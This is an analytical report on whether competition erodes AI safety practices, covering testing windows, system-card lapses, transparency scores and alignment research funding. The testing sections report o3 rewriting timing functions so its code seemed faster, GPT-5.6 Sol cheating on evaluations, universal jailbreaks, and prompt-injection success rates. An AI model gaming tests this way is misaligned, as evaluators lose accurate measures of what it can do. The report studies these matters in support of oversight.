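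Some AI safeguards, like reactor maintenance, also keep the product working. If a coding agent deletes customers' files or a chatbot keeps breaking down, the developer loses business, so competition should encourage it to fix the problem. Safety and output are much less closely linked for catastrophic misuse, because a model can help someone plan an attack without any interruption to the service. Improving the product may even make it more dangerous, since the skills that help a biologist may also help a poisoner.

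The reactors in Hausman's study were also already running, so their owners weren't racing rivals to open them. The study therefore has little bearing on safeguards that delay an AI model's release.

### When players in a race choose the unsafe option

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied a race more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and paired, who each represented a company competing for technological supremacy.

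In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

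Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback, which would wipe out all of a player's earnings from the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was a set maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

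The table applies these rules to a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe. The first three results are calculations of a player's expected points, and the last column shows how often participants actually chose Unsafe from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | One Unsafe move | Always Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 64% |
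| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 56% |

Even at the highest risk, one Unsafe move is worth making against this rival because it turns a tie into a win and adds only a 10 percent risk of losing everything. The rival can reason the same way, so neither player can count on staying ahead with a single Unsafe move.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups chose Unsafe equally often. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play, but these attitudes did not predict it.

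The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main regressions.

The positive findings come from exploratory analysis. The researchers chose what to examine after seeing the data, which makes flukes more likely than if they had planned the tests in advance.

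The rival's previous move was the most robust predictor in the main regressions. When a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by roughly 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.6). That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

But the size of the effect depends on the method. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. That model lets each pair have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, so it may attribute some of the similarity between two players to their pair, whereas the main regressions attribute it to one player responding to the other.

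The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe, however, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

This evidence is too weak to count against the idea that developers who are hopelessly behind have little reason to cut safeguards. The race was also so short that few players were ever hopelessly behind.

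Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. The four strategies were to always play Safe, to always play Unsafe, to open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, and to open with Unsafe and then copy. When the tendency to copy top earners was strong, always playing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, opening with Unsafe and then copying did best at 60 percent, and opening with Safe and then copying did best at 90 percent.

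The simulation matched the real participants best when the link between earnings and choices was very weak and there was a lot of random behaviour. It therefore gives a plausible account of how unsafe play could spread, but only weak evidence that people in the experiment followed these strategies.

If real developers do respond to their rivals' last moves, they can respond only to the moves they see. Players in the experiment saw every move their rival made and how much risk the rival had built up. An AI company can read a competitor's new policy or notice an early launch, but it may never learn that the competitor cut its internal testing. Visible cuts to safeguards should therefore spread more easily than hidden ones.

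The experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe behaviour, because every participant had a rival and the researchers varied only the risk. The participants also competed for a £2 prize in a task that took about twenty minutes, and had no employees, customers or regulators to answer to.

Most importantly for the predictions, players had only one safeguard to keep or drop, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment is therefore evidence about when competitors abandon safety, but the hospital, garage and reactor studies are better evidence about which safeguards they abandon.

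## Testing time before release at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. The report drew on eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Such testing usually burdens a developer mainly by delaying release, so if competition first erodes the safeguards that cause the most delay, testing time should be cut early.

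### The testers' account and OpenAI's reply

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but "just days" with its latest models two years later. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's findings. OpenAI was then about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Someone familiar with its testing called the hurry "reckless" and said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less.

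Other complaints concerned which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI had committed to test for misuse by having experts fine-tune a model (train it further on selected data) to see whether it could then help with something like a biological weapon. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for instance, gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models.

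Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions saved during a model's development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. The company could keep changing the model and release a version that nobody outside the company has examined.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning. In these replies, OpenAI did not dispute that testing time had fallen, only whether safety had suffered.

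There is less evidence about why OpenAI cut testing time. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with, while Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) names DeepSeek. The person who complained about o3 blamed customer demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Demand puts more pressure on a company when customers can switch to a rival, but even a monopolist would want to release sooner to earn revenue sooner.

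OpenAI's testing was already rushed before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, so DeepSeek can't have started the problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it reportedly sent out launch party invitations before its safety team had run its tests. Yet outside red teamers had been working on versions of GPT-4o since early March. A single figure for "testing time" can mislead, because a model can have ten weeks of red-teaming and still go through a rushed final evaluation.

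### What more time finds

One person involved with GPT-4 recalled that testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them, at least with the methods of 2022, when testers were still working out what to look for.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that in one to three weeks, outside evaluators can run existing tests and try standard attacks, which often catch only the obvious problems. They usually have no time to design new tests, build software that lets the model work at its best, or repeat runs that went wrong. If a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. Telling these apart takes repeated attempts, so a hurried test will tend to make a model look less capable than it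 is.

In September 2024, after six days of testing o1-preview, METR had not seen the model outperform the best public models, but it could not put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had longer with o3 but still described the time as "relatively short" and said more effort would probably have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Even so, METR caught o3 cheating in 1 to 2 percent of test cases. In one timed task, the model rewrote the clock functions so that its program appeared to run faster, according to The Decoder.

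The stated length of a test can overstate the time that testers really had. METR published a log of its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025:

- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **7 November:** It received another checkpoint.
- **11 November:** OpenAI confirmed that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- **12 November:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
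- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its main results after the warning, which left about two days before the preliminary report was due to go out.

Outside testers sometimes give no formal assessment when they have too little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop.

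Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer must assign staff to oversee a longer evaluation, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Unless the developer is willing to hold back a finished model, testers who want more time have to start earlier, on a less finished version. Fixing the complaint about short tests would then worsen the complaint about testing unfinished checkpoints.

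### How long outside testers have had

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The table lists the testing periods that developers or testers have stated. Most come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. The GPT-5.6 figures are calculated from the model's preview date and dates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

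| Model | Release | Outside testers | Stated testing time or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Up to 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
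| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biology) | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June–July 2026 | Four private red-team groups | 23 days before a limited preview, 36 before general release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
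| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |

Testing time at OpenAI fell sharply at some point between GPT-4 and o1-preview, before the Financial Times story. It has not kept falling since. METR's time rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint exactly 20 working days before release, though it isn't clear that its access lasted until launch. Most of the other recent testing periods are shorter than the European benchmark, and all are far shorter than six months.

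These comparisons are rough because the GPT-4 figure covers many experts probing a model in many ways, while most of the later ones describe a single organisation running its own tests. Developers also leave many testing periods undisclosed, and the ones they disclose may not be typical. METR's three weeks with o3 are hard to reconcile with reports that testers had less than a week, unless different testers had very different access.

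GPT-5.6 had a longer testing window even though OpenAI still faced competition, probably in part because the model was more dangerous. OpenAI rated it High for both hacking and biological or chemical weapons, which made testing more valuable to the company. The American government also contributed to the longer window. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Of the window's 36 days, 13 fell between that preview and general release.

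Anthropic has given testers no more time than OpenAI has, and often less. The UK institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 but only three working days to test its successor. Short testing periods are therefore not unique to OpenAI's management. Competition could explain why both companies have them, but so could a change in testing methods that both adopted.

### Automation, smaller steps and more frequent releases

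Automation saves time in testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different dangerous requests. Running 10,000 such chips at once would take about three days. The best attack the search found succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards until that attack stopped working.

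But the search did not replace skilled testers. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected to find more. It had needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards in response, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not verify that the final version worked. Testers can find such a weakness in a few hours, but repairing it and checking the repair take longer, and a tight schedule leaves less time for that work.

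Automated tests can also stop working when models change. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, cheated so often that METR's (2026) estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. More time to build better tests might have helped, but running the same tests faster would not have.

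Testers had less time, but more information from OpenAI partly made up for this. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used automated review of the model's reasoning and a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the result "a big step forward". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also shared the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. One weakness is that METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block any conclusion based on non-public information, though METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

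METR now doubts that pre-release tests can show whether a model has stopped misbehaving or only learned to hide it, which is one of the most important questions. Answering it requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR has therefore begun periodic risk assessments, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds in 2026. Because these assessments aren't tied to a launch, they don't delay one, so a developer in a hurry has less reason to resist them.

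OpenAI could also defend short tests by arguing that many new models are only slightly better than the last. OpenAI (2025) found no significant increase in risk with GPT-4.5, and METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement. Two weeks may be enough to test such a model. But a developer needs some testing to learn that an improvement is small, and small improvements add up. OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold in all three categories in April 2025, and fifteen months later GPT-5.6 was at High in two of them.

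More frequent releases leave less time to test each model. METR's list has one report covering an OpenAI model in 2023 and five in 2025. If OpenAI tested every model for six months at that rate, several finished models would be waiting at any time. Repeated testing also builds experience, and OpenAI notes that its regular red teamers don't start from scratch with each model. But competition could still contribute to shorter testing, because rivals' launches are a reason to release more often, and OpenAI could choose to release fewer models and test each for longer.

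Overall, OpenAI cut testing time more than testing effort. It describes the safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release, and it used a lot of computing power to do it. A company would make that trade if a day's delay had become expensive, which fits the prediction that the safeguards that delay a release weaken first. But it would also do so if it had found a faster way to test, so the shorter testing windows alone don't show whether safeguards eroded or testing became more efficient.

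The missing fine-tuning tests are better evidence of erosion than the shorter testing time. Faster automated testing would not explain why OpenAI ran these tests on older models but reportedly not on newer, more capable ones. The tests also require money, special datasets and outside experts, so avoiding delay may not have been the only reason to skip them.

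## Published safety reports

A developer can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results. Most customers would never notice, because few read system cards. Cards also don't have to delay a launch, since a company can publish them afterward. The prediction that safeguards weaken early if customers don't notice them can therefore be tested more cleanly with system cards than with testing time. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released important products with a late card or none.

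### What a card contains and who reads it

Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the agent, how outside red teamers got past some of its refusals, and how the agent scored on tests of privacy, bias, factual accuracy and dangerous abilities. One test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI on a web page. When the test included images, one type of attack succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI added protections and in 1 of 38 afterwards.

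Researchers, other experts and policymakers are the main readers of safety reports, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). A few customers read them too. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer, found it "a little concerning" when one was missing. In a post warning that xAI was losing developers' trust, Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that Grok 4 had no safety report. Complaints like these do a company little harm unless customers leave.

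### Four lapses in 2025

| Product | First release | Card published | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | The card would come with wider access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | Testing was complete and a report was on its way |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None planned | – | Not a frontier model |
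| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | None |

Critics measured these lapses against two public promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. In Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risk assessments and to explain what part outsiders played in assessing the risks. They could withhold details if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit. The passages quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) contain no deadline, so companies could argue about when a report was due.

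OpenAI used that leeway with Deep Research, which it first offered only to subscribers paying $200 a month. The next day it added a note to its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), promising a card when it widened access. The note also disclosed that OpenAI had rated the agent a medium risk, the highest rating at which its framework then allowed a release. OpenAI published the card on the day that $20 subscribers got the agent, as Willison (2025) noted. For the 22 days in between, the public had the rating without the results behind it.

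Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Two weeks later it published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. Google was still calling the model a preview, although it was already promoting it to American college students. A longer report followed in late June.

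*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, calling the sparse model card part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model was available to every user. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

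Releasing a model before finishing its safety tests would weaken protection for the public, whereas withholding the results of finished tests would weaken only scrutiny. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. A Google spokesperson told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that checked its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also told TIME that the institute received the model only after its release. A model card published promptly, with the names of the outside testers and the dates of their tests, would have made that clear in March.

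OpenAI had a better argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Its o3 and o4-mini models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside the White House pledge. But OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in testing, though not enough to block its release. Without a card, outsiders could not tell whether those risks were greater in GPT-4.1.

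xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) later showed how much the public had been missing. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts. xAI stressed that such a score measures knowledge, and doesn't necessarily mean more risk. It had also installed filters against biological and chemical weapons. But the card describes the product as it stood in August, so readers can't tell whether those filters were running in July.

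None of the companies blamed its rivals. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown, but they also mention the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, which began at about the same time. Competition explains the late cards better than the missing GPT-4.1 card. Postponing a card lets a company launch sooner. OpenAI could have launched GPT-4.1 on the same day and published a card weeks later, but it seems to have thought the card wasn't worth the effort.

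### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured disclosure more broadly. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators:

- 34 on what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power
- 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards
- 36 on how people use it and how the company monitors that use

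Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

Much of that fall may come from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, which tends to raise a score because companies can add information that outsiders would not find. The 2025 index also covered four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), whose scores averaged about 22.

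Comparing the same companies in both years gives a smaller decline. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, but Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of the nine, and these average a drop of only about 6 points. The average also hides large movements in both directions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
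| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

There are too few unchanged indicators to reliably rank the kinds of disclosure by how far they fell. The clearest reversals mostly concern how companies build their models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much data it used, OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used, though it still gave the type. Fewer companies described the stages of training. Some of the losses concerned safety. OpenAI wrote much less about enforcing its usage rules in the o3 system card than it had for GPT-4, and Meta, which had earlier listed the harmful behaviours it tried to prevent, did not do so for Llama 4.

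These examples suggest that disclosure can also help rivals, a drawback that the earlier rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard did not make explicit. Anthropic cited protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property as its reason for disclosing nothing on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Competition can therefore make a company secretive even when secrecy saves no time or money. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data.

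Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that strong capability results attract customers, while risk results could help injured customers sue. If so, liability may discourage companies from publishing risk results, even though it should encourage them to prevent injuries.

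Business customers may still make a difference. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask for evidence. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. All four wrote their own reports, which could have inflated their scores, but the other three companies that did so (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only about 36. This is weak evidence because it covers only seven companies, and Amazon, one of the four that sell mainly to businesses, scored just 39.

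### The recovery

AI companies published safety reports more regularly after the summer of 2025, most visibly xAI. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, the day the company launched the model. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed in April and covers tests of malicious use, loss of control, weapons knowledge, hacking and harmful manipulation. xAI has also published a card for Grok 4.5.

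OpenAI expanded what its system cards cover. With GPT-5.1, it reported new tests of how its models respond to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, or who are becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched Deep Research, it treated a limited release as too small to require a card, but in 2026 it published a separate card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

In 2026, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. It committed to publishing one every three to six months. The reports explain how the models' abilities, the ways those abilities could cause harm, and the company's safeguards fit together. Readers would otherwise have to work this out themselves from several system cards, each of which describes one model at launch.

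Like METR's periodic assessments, Risk Reports come out on a schedule and don't delay a launch, but customers may use a new model for months before the next report. Anthropic also writes the reports itself, so unless outsiders can check the evidence, they are only as reliable as the company's own account of its risks.

### Law, embarrassment and low cost

New legal duties best explain why developers published safety reports regularly in 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework two days before the law took effect and stated that it complied.

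xAI published its earlier cards before the governor signed the Californian law, so that law can't explain them. European rules might, since they took effect on 2 August 2025, 18 days before the date on the Grok 4 card, and xAI noted that the card covered versions available in the EU. But as Wan and colleagues point out, the European rules require little public disclosure, and penalties did not begin until a year later.

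Embarrassment may have pushed some companies to publish. Google published its Gemini card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, and xAI published its Grok 4 card about a month after Nolan's. This timing is only suggestive, because Google had promised a report before the article appeared. Within a day of launching Deep Research, OpenAI had promised a card for it, so weeks of criticism can't have prompted that promise. Criticism also didn't change OpenAI's mind about GPT-4.1 at the time.

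The transparency index offers better evidence that outside attention leads companies to disclose more. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protect model weights from theft. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed their measures, some because the researchers asked.

Model cards also take little work to produce. Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card ran to six pages and xAI's Grok 4 card to about seven before the references, and both companies said they had already done the tests. This made it easy to resume publishing, but it can't explain the change on its own, because cards took just as little work when the companies were late with them.

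### Visibility to customers and to everyone else

The lapses fit the prediction that safeguards customers don't notice weaken early, but the recovery shows that this prediction is incomplete. Customers did not become more interested in safety reports between 2025 and 2026, but journalists and lawmakers noticed the missing cards, and California then made publication compulsory. Transformer criticised Google while the Gemini card was still missing, pointing out that the company's launch announcement did not contain the word "safety".

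A missing card is unusually easy to spot because anyone can look for it on launch day. OpenAI's reported failure to run fine-tuning tests was much harder to notice, because outsiders learned of it only from people involved in testing and from careful reading of what OpenAI had published. Safeguards that customers can't see but the press or a regulator can should therefore recover sooner than those that only a company's staff can see.

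The same reasoning suggests that the content of cards will weaken next. A regulator can easily check that a developer published a card on time, but can't tell from the card alone whether the developer gave its testers enough time or left out an awkward result. A developer under pressure could meet its deadline with a thinner report, as Google did in April 2025 when it responded to complaints about a missing card by publishing a six-page one.

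## Long-horizon alignment research at AI companies

Alignment research that may take years to produce results has few protections against competitive pressure. Outsiders can easily notice a missing system card, but they can't see how many chips a developer gives to this research.

Much of the safety research at AI companies also improves the current product by making the model more reliable, better at following instructions or harder to misuse, and customers notice at least some of the difference. Long-horizon research deals with problems that current models pose only mildly or not at all. One is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise an AI system whose work they can no longer judge.

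In terms of the earlier rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard, long-horizon alignment research causes no delay (d = 0), but customers also pay nothing extra for it (w = 0). Its direct cost (c) is high and rises as competition makes the next model more urgent. The main remaining reason to fund it is the chance of preventing a future disaster. But published research helps every developer, including those that spent nothing on it, so each can hope that another will do the work.

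Some long-horizon alignment research survives by becoming a product feature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that researchers first developed this as a safety technique. It also made models much more helpful, because they began responding to what users asked for instead of merely predicting the next words.

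Safety research also helps companies recruit. Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. That job is at least partly product work, so a company can attract people who worry about the distant future without doing much long-horizon research.

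### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning more capable systems. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. This was long-horizon research, done in addition to OpenAI's work on making ChatGPT safe.

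OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company did not explain how it would count the 20%. One person familiar with the team's work said its members never learned whether they would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in 2023 and its supply doubled every year. A promise of 20 units a year would fall from 20 percent of the company's computing power in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth, and a promise of 5 units a year would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. Under either reading, the pledge would have become easier to keep as the company grew, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

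The team still got far less than the promised 20 percent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more chips in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

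OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It could have argued that it had until 2027 to keep the pledge and that other teams' work counted, since its announcement had said many teams would contribute. But in May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. They thus confirmed the move away from long-horizon research but presented it as better science.

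Leike's complaint about products is consistent with competitive pressure, but the people who spoke to Kahn also described a power struggle. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage worsened after Altman's return, when nobody left on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Nobody in Kahn's account linked a refused request for chips to a particular rival's launch.

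Both explanations could be right. A product team that loses its chips can point to lost sales or a late launch, but a team working on a four-year problem needs a powerful supporter each time the company sets its quarterly budget. Competition may therefore explain why Superalignment depended on Sutskever, even if the team lost him because of office politics.

Superalignment is also evidence against a simple version of the prediction that safeguards that delay a release weaken first. It didn't delay any launch, yet within a year OpenAI was denying it the computing power it needed. When chips are scarce, a safeguard that uses many of them can be as vulnerable as one that takes a long time.

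OpenAI has since closed two more teams whose names suggest similar work. In October 2024 it broke up AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell and Hadfield, left at the same time. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small group it had formed in September 2024 to promote the company's mission among its staff and the public. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

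Neither team mainly did technical research, so their closures are weak evidence about long-horizon alignment work. Counting disbanded teams is also a poor measure of such work, because the members may continue the same research elsewhere in the company, and a team that still exists can lose most of its resources.

### Which topics companies published on

Delaney and colleagues counted papers to estimate what AI companies were researching. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with an online archive of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept the 80 papers that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the topic that fitted best.

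They also asked whether research on each topic would benefit a company by improving its reputation, making it easier to comply with regulation or making its product more useful. The last column shows how they expected companies' efforts to change.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Improve how models learn from people's judgements | 31 | No large fall |
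| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty | Make models report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
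| Safety by design | Develop safer alternatives to current AI methods | 2 | Little change |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | Little change |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Little change |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | Some growth |

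The topics with the weakest incentives had them for different reasons. Safety by design would take years and would probably not improve any product soon. If several companies' AI systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company's share of the liability is low. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public, and courts may be more likely to find the company negligent later because it knew about the danger. Liability can discourage companies from investigating risks, much as it may discourage them from publishing test results.

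There is less long-horizon work than the large number of papers on human feedback suggests, because the topic includes methods that companies already use in chatbots as well as speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges who is right. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that bring benefits sooner.

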